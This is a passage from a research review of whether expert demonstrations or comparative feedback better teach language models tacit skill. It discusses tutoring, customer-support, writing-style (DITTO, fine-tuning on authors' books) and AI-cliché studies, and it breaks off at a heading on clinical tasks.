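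Praise was probably common in the novices' replies throughout the collection, because Wang, Zhang and colleagues found the excerpts by searching for phrases that tutors used after a mistake, including "good try" and "great try" as well as "incorrect" and "not quite". Where both replies contained praise, GPT-4o couldn't have learned the value of praise from the difference between them. It may have learned it from the experts' examples, or from a habit that novices and experts shared. But it may not have needed the conversations, because the guidance it wrote without them also had two steps on the pupil's confidence and the tutor's tone.

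Comparisons between a model's own replies might have been enough to teach the other main lesson, holding back the answer. *Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation* (Maurya, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier study in which ChatGPT, acting as a tutor, gave away the solution 66% of the time. If that chance applied independently to each reply, exactly one of two replies to the same pupil would give away the solution in $2 \times 0.66 \times 0.34$, or about 45%, of pairs. A tutor could therefore teach that model to hold back by choosing between its replies. Choosing would be less useful for teaching it to suggest a picture if it rarely did so.

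Another difficulty is that GPT-4o scored replies it had written itself, following its own guidance. Rescoring with a different company's model, Grok 4 Fast, gave similar results. Cho and colleagues also had eight people with tutoring experience rate 40 of the replies. Their rankings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.79 for caring but only 0.54 for usefulness, so the scores are less reliable for the quality that depends most on knowing how to teach.

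GPT-4o also scored the experts' replies 0.675 points below its own best ones, whereas the teachers in the earlier study had rated experts above GPT-4 in every condition. This is possibly because Cho and colleagues had changed the definition of usefulness to favour replies that don't give the answer. When a pupil said that 15 − 6 was 11, for example, one expert counted down from 15 to 9, which teaches a method but also gives the answer. So although novices caught up with the experts on this scale, they may not have become as good at teaching.

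Finally, the novices could use what GPT-4o learned from the conversations only if it could be put into written instructions. Anything in those instructions that the teachers had left out of their interviews was therefore only what Collins calls relational knowledge. The experiment couldn't detect a standard that nobody can put into words, because GPT-4o would have had to leave it out too.

### Chats by the best support agents

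*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) comes closer to testing what a model can pass on without first turning it into rules. The study followed 5,172 customer support agents who answered technical questions by chat for a large software company. Some of them received an AI assistant that suggested replies, which they could use, edit or ignore. Because agents got access at different times, the researchers could compare those who had it with those who didn't yet.

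The best customer-support agents tend to ask more questions before offering a solution, much as a good tutor asks a pupil for 6 times 9 before correcting the wrong answer of 99. Managers coached agents every week but, according to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, often just pointed out a weak figure, such as the time an agent took per chat, without suggesting a better approach.

The assistant's developer fine-tuned GPT-3 on past chats, labelled with outcomes such as whether the agent had solved the problem and how long it took, and gave extra weight to chats by top performers. As an invented example, suppose top performers ask a diagnostic question first in 80% of their chats and other agents in 40%, and each group wrote half the chats. A model that copies all the chats equally will ask first 60% of the time. If the developer counts each top performer's chat three times, this rises to 70%. The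 developer then trained the model further to favour empathy and relevant technical documents, using a method similar to InstructGPT's, which learned from both demonstrations and comparisons.

Agents solved 15% more problems per hour on average with the assistant. The least skilled fifth improved by 36%. The most skilled fifth didn't improve significantly, and their customers were slightly less satisfied and slightly less likely to get their problem solved. Agents in their first month also gained more than those with longer experience, and agents with more than a year's experience gained nothing in problems solved per hour. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't.

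One would expect this if the assistant passed on the best agents' methods, since those agents would have little to learn from their own methods. But novices could also have gained because the assistant linked to the company's technical documents and improved agents' English, especially in the Philippines, where most of them worked.

### Similar language and sudden outages

The researchers also checked whether less skilled agents had begun to write like the best ones. They measured the similarity of agents' messages on a scale where 1 means the same in meaning. The average similarity between high- and low-skilled agents was 0.55 without the assistant and 0.61 with it. An agent's own messages from one month to the next had a similarity of about 0.67, so the increase closed half the gap to that level. Low-skilled agents changed their writing more than high-skilled ones did.

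Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive, because a change in customers' questions would also change what agents write. A simpler problem is that agents who copy suggestions from the same assistant will sound more alike even if none of them has learned anything.

Outages made it possible to test whether agents had learned from the assistant. During outages, agents who had used it still finished their chats 15% to 25% faster than before they first got it. The benefit was small after one month of use and larger after three. Agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start stayed faster, while those who had often ignored them showed no improvement. Agents may have learned by trying a suggestion and seeing how the customer reacted, much as the medical students improved by going back to the video between stitches.

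However, outages were rare, so the estimates are imprecise, and the customers who wrote in during them may have had different problems. Agents who followed suggestions closely may have been quicker learners anyway. The researchers could measure only speed for individual chats, so they couldn't tell whether these agents also solved more problems during outages.

*Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba in which AI help improved the speed and manner of agents' interactions with customers, but not how well agents resolved the underlying problem. The AI help also disrupted the top performers' work. Like the tutoring experiments, this one found clearer improvement in the manner of replies than in their substance.

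### Which chats to copy

The support study shows that a model trained on a large record of work can help novices, and probably teach them something, without anyone writing down what the best workers do. It doesn't show that demonstrations alone are enough. Most of the chats weren't demonstrations in the strict sense, because ordinary agents wrote them during normal work and some went badly. The outcome labels and the extra weight for top performers marked some chats as better than others. This is comparative information, though it came from business records instead of an expert choosing between two replies.

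The study only compared having one assistant with having none, so the gains could have come from any part of the assistant's training. To separate the effects of demonstrations from those of comparative feedback, the developer would have had to train one assistant on top performers' chats alone, another on all chats without labels or weights, and a third on experts' choices between replies.

The assistant also needed many past chats to learn from, and it offered no suggestions on topics with too few. It cut chat times most on moderately rare problems, by 14%, compared with about 10% for the most common ones. Most agents had little practice with these rarer problems, but together they had left enough examples for the model to learn from.

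## Four writing samples against 500 choices

Shaikh and colleagues ran a version of the test that the customer support study lacked. One person wrote four emails and made 500 choices between model-written emails, and the researchers compared what a model could learn from each set. This is probably one of the smallest comparisons of demonstrations and comparative feedback so far, but also the most direct.

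The test used the four emails to train a model with DITTO (Demonstration ITerated Task Optimization), a method Shaikh and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025. DITTO builds its own comparisons from the demonstrations, which affects what the test can show.

### Turning seven texts into hundreds of pairs

DITTO begins with a short round of SFT on the demonstrations, which stops before the model memorises them. The model then writes ten attempts at each task the expert has done, so seven demonstrations lead to 70 attempts. DITTO pairs each attempt with the expert's text for the same task and always counts the expert's text as the winner, so nobody has to read the attempts. It then trains the model on these pairs with DPO. After ten training steps the updated model writes 70 new attempts, and in the main experiments this happened four times.

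Unlike SFT, training on these pairs also marks some text as a mistake. If the model keeps writing "I hope this email finds you well" and the expert never does, the phrase appears only in losing texts, and DPO makes it less likely.

Each training step uses about 24 pairs of three kinds:

- About 17 of them (70%) set the expert's text against an attempt by the current model, to correct the faults it still has.
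- About 5 (20%) set the expert's text against an attempt by an earlier version, so that the model doesn't overfit to its latest mistakes.
- About 2 (10%) set a later version's attempt against an earlier one's. Without these, everything except the expert's text would count as equally bad.

The last kind assumes that each version is better than the one before, but in tests, performance fell by 3.4% in the second round before it rose. The assumption that the expert's text is better also holds only on average, since the model may occasionally write something the expert would prefer.

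Shaikh and colleagues prove that DITTO can, under certain conditions, produce better work than the demonstrations. But the method treats the demonstrator as the best possible writer by the standard in question. The proof therefore matters only when the demonstrations fall short of what the demonstrator wants.

### Twenty authors and sixteen email writers

The researchers first tested DITTO on texts by ten students, who had written emails and blog posts on controversial topics, and ten journalists. For each person, they trained a copy of Mistral 7B Instruct, a small model, on seven of that person's texts. GPT-4 then read another text by the same person and picked which of two outputs resembled it more. The table shows how often GPT-4 picked each method's output.

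| Method | Students' texts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| DITTO | 71.7% | 82.5% |
| SFT | 56.8% | 73.9% |
| SPIN, an earlier method that also trains on the model's own attempts | 51.6% | 62.1% |
| GPT-4 with the seven texts in its prompt | 63.9% | 53.7% |
| Mistral with the seven texts in its prompt | 46.9% | 40.4% |

DITTO averaged 77% across the two sets. Its lead over GPT-4 on the students' texts wasn't statistically significant, and SFT's results ranged from 18% to 86% depending on the student. GPT-4 was also an imperfect judge. When the researchers gave it a real text by the right student and one by another student on the same topic, it chose correctly 82% of the time.

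A more basic limitation is that GPT-4 judged whose voice a text had, not whether the writer had made good decisions. A tutor's decision to hold back an answer, for example, has little to do with voice.

Sixteen people, many of them PhD students with experience prompting language models, then tried DITTO on their own emails. Each wrote two emails for each of two tasks, and later compared outputs for two new tasks without knowing which method had produced them. Each method appeared in 128 comparisons. DITTO won 68.8% of its comparisons and SFT won 55.5%. GPT-4 won 51.6% with the user's four emails in its prompt, 46.9% with instructions that the user had written and refined, and 27.3% with neither.

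GPT-4 did only slightly better when shown examples than when given instructions, with 66 wins to 60. DITTO and SFT learned from the same four emails, so the gap between them comes from the training algorithm. Neither comparison tests whether demonstrations are better than choices.

The researchers also removed parts of DITTO to see which mattered, again using the students' texts:

| Version | Win rate |
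|---|---|
| Complete | 70.1% |
| Without pairs of later and earlier attempts | 68.1% |
| Without pairs of the expert's text and earlier attempts | 63.6% |
| With all attempts written at the start | 57.3% |
| With a new reference model each round, as in SPIN | 45.8% |

The exact mix of pairs mattered less than using fresh attempts and keeping the reference model fixed. Adding demonstrations helped less after the first few. Three demonstrations improved performance by about 12% over one, and seven improved it by about 15% over one.

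### Four emails and 500 pairs

For the main test, one researcher wrote four emails and labelled 500 pairs of Mistral's outputs. Two emails invited lab mates to have ice cream, and two told students there would be no seminar. One invitation ended "Be there or be a melted ice cream cone".

The researchers trained one copy of Mistral on the four emails with DITTO and others on up to 500 of the choices with ordinary DPO. When the pairs came from the original Mistral, even 500 choices brought no gain relative to DITTO. When the pairs came from a version already fine-tuned on the four emails, the choices helped more, but it would still have taken more than 500 to match DITTO.

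The first result looks like a failure of coverage. Mistral's own emails were probably fairly conventional, so hardly any pair would have contained something like the melted ice cream cone. As the earlier calculation showed, five hundred pairs can easily miss a reply that a model rarely writes. Still, the failure wasn't inevitable, because in Geng and colleagues' experiment a preference for one more heading pushed a model far beyond both replies in the comparison. Here, a preference for the less stiff of two stiff emails evidently didn't push the model far enough, or didn't push it in the right direction.

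In the second case the model had already learned from the emails, so its attempts should have varied in more of the right ways. But the winner of each pair was still the better of two imitations, whereas in most of DITTO's pairs the winner is the real email. Both methods had the four demonstrations by then, so the result is that 500 additional choices helped less than the pairs DITTO made from the same emails without asking the writer for anything more.

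Both methods used DPO, so the loss can't explain the difference. The source of the pairs or their timing could. DITTO collected new attempts every ten steps, while the 500 choices were a fixed set, and DITTO lost almost 13 points when all its attempts were collected at the start. A person who judged new pairs as the model improved might have needed far fewer than 500.

The evidence is also thin. Shaikh and colleagues call the test a preliminary approximation. The only annotator had helped develop DITTO, and the win rates come from 20 pairs of outputs. Two equally good models would often split 20 comparisons as unevenly as 13 to 7. The task may also have favoured demonstrations, because this writer's emails were so unlike a model's usual ones. Someone with a more formal style might have found acceptable emails among those Mistral generated.

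Four against 500 also exaggerates the saving in effort. At ten minutes per email and ten seconds per choice, the emails would take 40 minutes and the choices 83. (These emails were short, so the real difference was probably larger.)

Nothing in the test suggests that choices can't convey the writer's standard in principle. DITTO trains on comparisons, and they work because one of the two texts is usually the writer's own.

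### Larger budgets

No published study seems to have repeated this test with more people, but Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, asked a similar question on a larger scale. They trained models on 100 to 20,000 examples and varied the share that were demonstrations. The rest were preference pairs. The four tasks were summarising, giving helpful answers, following precise instructions and solving school mathematics problems.

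Using only demonstrations worked best with fewer than 1,000 examples. Above that, the best share of pairs grew with the number of examples. In three of the tasks, 5,000 examples with a quarter of them demonstrations did about as well as 20,000 with three quarters demonstrations. Pairs may also be cheaper. For the mathematics problems, which GPT-4o annotated, a demonstration cost $0.0023 and a pair cost $0.0011.

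Leaving out demonstrations altogether worked badly, especially in mathematics. These models hadn't been trained to follow instructions, and they often gave an answer with no working. DPO on 10,000 pairs produced some working but hardly improved accuracy. Using a tenth of the budget or less for demonstrations first improved results by 15% to 20%. Raghavendra and colleagues suggest that DPO's penalty for moving away from the reference model made it hard for the model to learn a way of answering that it rarely used. Weakening the penalty helped slightly.

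This result supports starting with demonstrations and continuing with comparisons, the order that also worked best for robots. It is weaker evidence about tacit judgment, because the examples came from large datasets rather than from one expert, and two of the four tasks had answers that a program could check.

### What the expert does and what the expert wants

Unlike human choices, DITTO's pairs count every difference between the expert's text and the model's as an improvement, including differences the expert doesn't care about.

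*Inverse reinforcement learning*, which tries to work out from someone's behaviour what reward they are pursuing, shows why. Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations for LLM Alignment*, describe a version that trains a classifier to tell demonstrations from the model's own replies. If $D(y \mid x)$ is the probability the classifier gives to reply $y$ being a demonstration, the reward is

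$$r(y \mid x) = \log \frac{D(y \mid x)}{1 - D(y \mid x)}$$

For a perfect classifier, this reward is the logarithm of how many times more likely the expert is than the model to write that reply. The same calculation works for a single trait. Suppose a tutor withholds the answer in 80% of replies and the model does so in 1%. Withholding the answer has a reward of $\log 80$, or 4.4. If the tutor also opens with the pupil's name in 90% of replies, purely from habit, and the model does so in 10%, using the name has a reward of $\log 9$, or 2.2. The method rewards this habit half as much as the norm of withholding the answer, although the tutor wouldn't mind if the model stopped using the name.

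Sun and van der Schaar warn that a reward model built naively from demonstrations can fail because the demonstrator always differs from the model in ways unrelated to quality. DITTO has no separate classifier, but its comparison pairs have the same problem. Human choices can help separate habits from norms, so they may still be useful after DITTO training.

*Beyond Imitation* (2025) shows that, under standard assumptions, SFT is mathematically equivalent to a form of inverse reinforcement learning, so a model trained only to copy demonstrations also implicitly learns a reward for each token. In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), models trained explicitly on a reward learned from experts' reasoning did better than SFT models in most of the settings tested, which included medical questions.

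SFT can also be a poor way to use demonstrations because new training can damage what a model already knows. DITTO shares this problem. After training on one author's texts, Mistral's score on a programming test fell from 31% to 13%, though sending programming questions to the original model avoided the loss. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) gives a model a demonstration in its prompt and uses what it then writes to teach the same model without the demonstration. This method produced better results on new tasks than SFT and much less forgetting. A weak result for SFT therefore doesn't by itself show that the demonstrations lacked something.

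### The same texts in a stronger model's prompt

A capable model may not need training. Cho, Sharma and colleagues (2025) reused the two collections of student and news texts in *Tuning-Free Personalized Alignment via Trial-Error-Explain In-Context Learning*. Hyundong Cho also worked on DITTO, so this isn't an independent replication. With an author's texts in its prompt, Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model, beat DITTO's version of Mistral in 74% of comparisons on the students' texts and 86.5% on the news articles. Claude may have seen the news articles in its original training, since it beat DITTO on them 54% of the time even without examples.

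DITTO won only 25% of comparisons against the authors' own texts for students and 10% for journalists. Claude, given the examples, won 43.5% and 53.5%. DITTO's high win rates therefore showed that it was better than the alternatives of the time, but not that it had fully captured anyone's style.

The researchers then added comparisons similar to DITTO's to the prompt. The model wrote an attempt, compared it with the author's text and explained the differences. The attempt and explanation then went into the prompt for the next try. On the students' texts, this raised Claude's win rate against the real authors from 43.5% to 54.5%, and GPT-4o's from 21% to 31%.

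Most of the gain came from the explanations. Adding the failed attempts alone raised the score by 2.5 points for each model, and adding the explanations raised it by another 8.5 points for Claude and 7.5 for GPT-4o. The models wrote these explanations themselves, with no further information from the authors, so putting the difference into words helped them use what the pairs already contained.

The method worked only when the attempts were the model's own. GPT-4o did worse with a prompt full of Claude's mistakes than with the examples alone. Smaller models, including Mistral 7B, also did poorly with the method because they tended to copy the bad examples.

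### Edits

Many of the emails in DITTO's user study began as GPT-4 drafts, which users could edit or ignore. On average, users changed nearly half of the draft (a difference of 0.43 on a scale based on the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other).

An edit is both a demonstration and a comparison, because the user supplies a finished text and shows that they prefer it to the draft. It can also help separate norms from habits, since the user could have changed anything they left in place. For example, someone who always opens with the reader's name but doesn't care about it may not add the name to a draft that lacks it.

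Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, analyse when it is better to treat edits as demonstrations and when as comparisons. Let $d$ be the distance between the model's replies and ideal ones, where 0 means that the two have the same probabilities and 1 means that they never overlap. If a user has at least a probability $\gamma$ of turning any draft into the ideal reply, then under the researchers' assumptions

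$$d_{\text{after editing}} \le (1-\gamma)\, d_{\text{before editing}}$$

If $d$ is 0.8 before editing, a thorough editor with a $\gamma$ of 0.75 brings it down to 0.2 or less. An editor who fixes only one or two things at a time, with a $\gamma$ of 0.1, could leave it as high as 0.72. SFT copies the edited texts, including any remaining faults, and more edits of the same kind don't help. DPO only needs the edited text to be better than the draft, but it depends on coverage.

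The researchers tested this with a language model in the role of the user. It edited summaries and emails to fit a hidden list of preferences, applying either the whole list or a random part of it. The table shows how much editing a thorough user had to do after training, so lower is better:

| Training | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
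|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| SFT | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| SFT and DPO together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

As the theory predicts, SFT did much better than DPO on summaries after thorough edits and somewhat worse after partial ones. On emails, DPO did better after both kinds of edits. Training with both methods on the same edits was by far the best approach for summaries but not for emails. DPO's poor results on summaries may be partly due to a training fault, since the models tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit. The simulated user's preferences were already written down, so the experiment can't show whether edits convey tacit judgment.

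*Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) identifies two other drawbacks of edits. The draft influences what the user writes, and users don't edit a draft that is merely adequate, so the lack of edits doesn't distinguish it from an excellent one. One email reproduced by Shaikh and colleagues seems to show the draft's influence. The user cut most of GPT-4's draft but kept its subject line, and the new version is still "excited about" the programme and "reaching out". Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues therefore have the user write each text from scratch. The model makes its own attempt, compares the two and revises a written description of the user's preferences, then drops anything that the user's other texts don't support. Adding this description to the examples in the prompt improved results by up to 9%, though here too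 the user was a language model with a list of preferences.

*AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) started with 1,282 paragraphs that a language model had drafted and professional writers had improved. The researchers used 1,000 of them both to train models to edit by imitating the writers' changes and to train a reward model to score paragraphs. The editing models then produced 20 new versions of each of 100 drafts. Nine experienced writers ranked the original draft, a random edited version that scored at least as well as the draft, and the version that the reward model scored highest. The drafts had an average rank of 2.26, the random versions 2.09 and the highest-scoring versions 1.58, where 1 is best, so imitating the edits helped a little and using the reward model to choose among many imitations helped much more.

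The reward model learned from pairs, each an edited paragraph labeled as better than its draft, and from quality scores of 1 to 10 for both versions. On a benchmark of other people's judgments of writing, a model trained on the pairs alone agreed with 67.7% of the judgments, one trained on the scores alone with 73.4%, and one trained on both with 74.3%. The scores show how much better one paragraph is than another, which Zhao and colleagues argue comparisons leave out.

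## Fine-tuning on an author's complete works

DITTO used at most seven texts by each writer. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025, revised 2026) fine-tuned a model on all of an author's books and asked people to judge the results. They wanted evidence for a legal dispute about whether AI imitations compete with the original books, but their study also shows what a very large set of demonstrations can do.

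### Imitating 50 authors

The human competitors were 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes. Nearly all held or were working towards a Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the highest American degree in the field. They wrote excerpts of up to 450 words, each imitating one of 50 acclaimed authors, such as Han Kang, Salman Rushdie or Junot Díaz. For each excerpt, they had to write a new version of a passage by the author, working from a detailed summary of it, 20 sample passages and a description of the author's style. Three writers imitated each author, with no time limit.

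Three AI models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) did the same task with the same material in their prompts. For 30 of the authors, all living, the researchers also bought the books, cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o summarise each one. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to write each passage from its summary. This is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), with each published passage as a demonstration. The researchers kept the test passages out of the training data.

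The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI excerpts in pairs, without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own work. When judging style, both groups also saw the author's original passage.

The results are odds ratios, which divide the odds that readers picked the AI text by the odds that they picked the human text, so 1 means no preference. If readers pick the AI text in a share $p$ of pairs, then

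$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{p/(1-p)}{(1-p)/p} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2$$

Because of the square, the ratios look more dramatic than the shares, which the table gives in brackets:

| Readers and question | AI with examples in the prompt | AI fine-tuned on the author's books |
|---|---|---|
| Trained readers, style | 0.16 (29%) | 8.16 (74%) |
| Trained readers, quality | 0.13 (27%) | 1.87 (58%) |
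| General readers, style | 1.06 (51%) | 16.65 (80%) |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 (57%) | 5.42 (70%) |

Trained readers went from clearly preferring the human text to preferring the AI text. Their new preference was strong for style but modest for quality (95% confidence interval about 52% to 63%).

One of the Díaz passages shows what fine-tuning changed. A man whose fiancée has found out about his fifty affairs takes her to a beach in New Zealand. In the original, he tries to hug her and she says "Don't". Gemini, with the examples in its prompt, wrote that "her sadness was a tangible thing, a wall you couldn't breach", and explained the man's guilt at length. All three trained readers found a human imitation closer to Díaz than Gemini's version. In the fine-tuned version, she wraps her arms around herself and says "Please don't", and all three preferred it to the same human imitation.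 One liked that it left the man's questions about his situation unasked.

A good writer often leaves out the explanation. This rule is partly explicit. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) notes that "Show, don't tell" was already a slogan of writing programmes in the 1940s. Knowing how much to leave out of a particular scene is harder.

With both groups of readers combined, the fine-tuned models won more than half of their comparisons for 29 of the 30 authors on style and for 28 on quality. General readers made seven in eight of these judgments. The number of books used for each author made no visible difference, although there were 22 by Haruki Murakami and only two by Tony Tulathimutte. But even two books contain hundreds of passages, so this doesn't suggest that a set of examples as small as four emails would have been enough.

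### Twenty examples and a whole shelf

Putting examples in a prompt didn't have the same effect as training on them. Claude 3 Sonnet, with a student's texts in its prompt, did beat a model trained with DITTO, which seems to conflict with this result, but the trained model was small and much weaker than Claude. Here, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, which was also one of the prompted models.

Fine-tuning also used far more data than prompting, on average 583 times as many tokens according to Chakrabarty and Dhillon, so the study can't show whether GPT-4o would have done better with several hundred passages in its prompt, or worse after training on only 20. The human writers worked from the same 20 samples, so the fine-tuned models had a large advantage over them too, unless a writer already knew the author's books well.

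The researchers also had GPT-4o correct grammar, awkward phrasing and inconsistencies in the fine-tuned excerpts, because fine-tuning sometimes introduced such mistakes. They regenerated any excerpt that left out part of the summary. These steps may account for some of the narrow lead in quality, but they are unlikely to explain the much larger change in style.

A more serious limitation for professional judgment is that every summary already gave the events, the characters and the point of view, so the models had to decide how to tell the scene but not what should happen in it. The equivalent in tutoring would be telling a model to send the pupil back to 6 times 9 and then judging only how it worded the reply. The fine-tuned models evidently made the many small decisions of style well, but the study can't show whether training on a tutor's replies would teach a model when to hold back an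 answer.

### Trained and general readers

The second lesson is that the effect of comparative feedback depends on who gives it. Suppose a developer had asked general readers to pick the better-written text in each pair of human and prompted AI excerpts, then trained a model on their choices. They would have picked the AI text about 57% of the time, so training would have pushed the model towards writing that trained readers rejected nearly three times in four.

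General readers also agreed much less with one another. The table shows their agreement on a scale (Fleiss' kappa) where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is complete agreement:

| Readers and question | Pairs with prompted AI | Pairs with fine-tuned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trained readers, style | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Trained readers, quality | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| General readers, style | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| General readers, quality | 0.08 | 0.12 |

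Averaging more readers' judgments can make up for low agreement. If we treat these figures as the reliability of a single reader, the formula for averaging several essay markers' scores gives a combined reliability of 0.62 for the 19 general readers who judged the quality of each prompted pair, and 0.68 for the three trained readers. But adding more general readers only gives a more precise measure of what general readers like.

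The two groups looked for different things. In an earlier round with 131 general readers, Chakrabarty and Dhillon analysed the reasons people gave for their choices. General readers mostly mentioned flow, clarity and how easy a text was to follow. Trained readers wrote about narrative voice, imagery, syntax and what a passage revealed about a character's inner life. The trained readers could therefore put part of their standard into words, at least when they had two texts to compare.

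Neither trained writers nor general readers are simply right about fiction, since general readers buy most of the books. But a developer who wants a model to write the way trained writers think it should needs those writers' choices or their work. Fine-tuning avoided the problem of picking judges only because others had already picked the authors. About two thirds of the 50 authors had won a major prize, so the demonstrations already reflected a good deal of comparison.

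The trained readers made 1,440 of the study's 10,920 judgments, but nobody trained a model on their judgments. Training GPT-4o on them might have taught it much of what the books did. Agreement among the trained readers was fair to good. A person wrote one text in each pair, so coverage would have been better than in pairs of model-written emails. Chakrabarty's earlier work with professional writers' edits also found that a reward model could identify better versions of a paragraph. The study therefore shows that expert demonstrations can succeed where comparisons by the wrong judges would fail, but it leaves open how they would fare against comparisons by judges like the trained readers.

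### Where the clichés came from

Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts, 3% of the fine-tuned ones and none of the human ones. The more confident Pangram was that AI had written a prompted excerpt, the less trained readers liked it, but its confidence was barely related to how much general readers liked the excerpt.

Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute the reversal to the loss of AI habits such as clichés. To measure clichés, they had Claude list those in each excerpt, kept the ones that two of the researchers agreed on, and calculated their share of the words. Before fine-tuning, clichés accounted for 16.4% of the link between Pangram's score and trained readers' choices, and all three measured style features together accounted for 25.4%. After fine-tuning, neither figure was clearly different from zero. The three features therefore left unexplained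 about three quarters of trained readers' dislike of detectable AI text, which fits the finding that written criteria failed to capture a large share of preferences in fiction.

The source of the clichés matters because GPT-4o had already been through preference training when the study began. If that training taught it to write in clichés, fine-tuning on books partly repaired damage done by earlier comparisons. If the clichés came from ordinary web text or from SFT, the comparisons had merely failed to remove them.

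Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) show in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* that not all language models write in this style. They took two versions of several models, one only pretrained on text and one trained further as an assistant, and had both continue the same human-written openings of stories, essays, articles and abstracts. Pangram flagged 9.2% of the pretrained versions' continuations and 98.5% of the assistant versions'. But assistant training usually includes both SFT and preference optimization, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

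They also found that much of the style is easy to remove. They measured the average difference in internal activity between the two versions of a model on 25 openings, then subtracted it while the assistant version wrote. Pangram's detection rate fell by 73 to 98 percentage points for 8 of 11 models, though it hardly changed for two others. A text that escapes detection may therefore have lost the assistant's usual style without gaining any particular author's. Fine-tuning a model on one novelist and having it imitate another would show how much of the improvement came from each change, but Chakrabarty and colleagues didn't try this.

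Evidence on the separate stages is limited to a single habit, the phrase "not X, but Y". *Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026) studied it in Mandarin and found that five commercial models used it 2.5 to 9.2 times as often as people did. The phrase is useful when somebody might believe X, but it becomes a tic when nobody has suggested X, as in a commentary that says Messi's World Cup title matters "not because he finally won". By the study's criteria, the context didn't call for the phrase in 52.8% of the models' uses, compared with 33.3% of a small sample of human uses.

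In all five families of open models examined, the phrase became more common after SFT, and in the two families with a DPO version, it increased again after DPO. This fits the preference data for those two, where the chosen answers were 14.7% and 26.5% more likely than the rejected ones to contain the phrase. Three of five reward models also scored the phrase higher than a reordered version, "Y, not X", even where the context didn't call for it.

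So both demonstrations and comparisons may have spread the habit. The evidence is observational, as Peng and colleagues point out, and most of the open models still used the phrase less than people did. Their results for two commercial models acting as judges are more worrying for comparative feedback, because both tended to prefer answers with the phrase by almost exactly the same margin whether or not the context called for it. Choices like these can teach a model to use the phrase more often but not when to use it. An experienced editor, though, might well have chosen differently from these models.

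Some researchers put more of the blame on human feedback. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), on the same habit in English, calls it "probably the decisive" source, but acknowledges that this is an inference. Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, argues that this later training isn't responsible. He counted 24 features, including bullet points and the phrase "delve into", in four pairs of models before and after instruction training, and found no statistically significant difference in any pair. But their average use, relative to human text, rose in three of the four pairs, once by nearly 1,200%, so the lack of significance probably reflects a noisy measure. He does show that some habits start earlier. Before any instruction training, one version of Llama used "delve into" about 178 times as often as human text did.

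Most likely, later training as a whole produces most of the assistant's style, and preference training contributes to it. No study has traced the clichés in GPT-4o's fiction to a particular stage. The reversal among trained readers is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears for the idea that books contain something choices can't convey. Fine-tuning on the books may have helped GPT-4o partly by removing habits it had learned from people with different tastes.

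### Showing the reasoning as well as the text

Finished texts, like finished operations, don't show the reasoning behind them, so two groups have tried to add it to the demonstrations.

Li, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *COIG-Writer*, collected 1,665 Chinese texts in 51 genres, from poems to advertisements. For each text, students reconstructed a prompt that might have led to it and the decisions a writer might have made. The researchers then fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on this data. Four graduate students judged its answers on 204 Chinese writing tasks against those of a model trained on 20,000 general examples. The model trained only on the writing data won 35.78% of comparisons. A version trained on both the writing data and the general examples won 62.75%.

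Li and colleagues credit the reasoning with giving the stories a more coherent structure. But they didn't train a model on the same 1,665 texts without the reasoning, so the texts alone might have produced the gain. The reasoning also came from students guessing at other people's decisions. If it helped, then plausible explanations are useful for training, but they may have little to do with the writer's own judgment.

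In *Creative Quality Alignment* (Zou and Xu, 2026), a questioner talked through decisions in fiction with an expert and asked about any step the expert skipped, much as interviewers had done with surgeons. Zou and Xu then trained another small model on about 100 of the resulting explanations. They argue that preference pairs convey little of this kind of reasoning.

Their test used 20 pairs of options for what should happen next in a story. They measured how much more strongly the context supported the better option than the worse one. This difference grew after training (p = 0.041), while 20 factual pairs showed no improvement. But they tested the model at seven points during training and reported the one with the best result. Only one other point had a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05, at 0.049, and neither result would be significant after a standard correction for seven tests.

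No person judged anything this model wrote. Zou and Xu consider human judgment unnecessary because a language model uses the same probabilities to assess a text and to write one. They argue that a model, unlike a human critic, must therefore get better at producing good writing as it gets better at recognising it. But, as with DPO, a model can widen the gap between the probabilities of two texts while making both less likely. That may have happened here, since the model gave lower probabilities to the real continuations of published stories after training than before.

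## Clinical tasks trained with and without rejected answers

Many clinical tasks, unlike fiction, have an answer key, which makes it easier to measure what a model gains from seeing wrong answers as well as right ones. *Fine Tuning Large Language Models for Medicine* (Savage, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared SFT with DPO on five such tasks and concluded that DPO helps most where the criteria are abstract. The study tested what rejected answers add to training, which is a narrower question than whether comparisons convey tacit judgment better than demonstrations do.

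### Results by task

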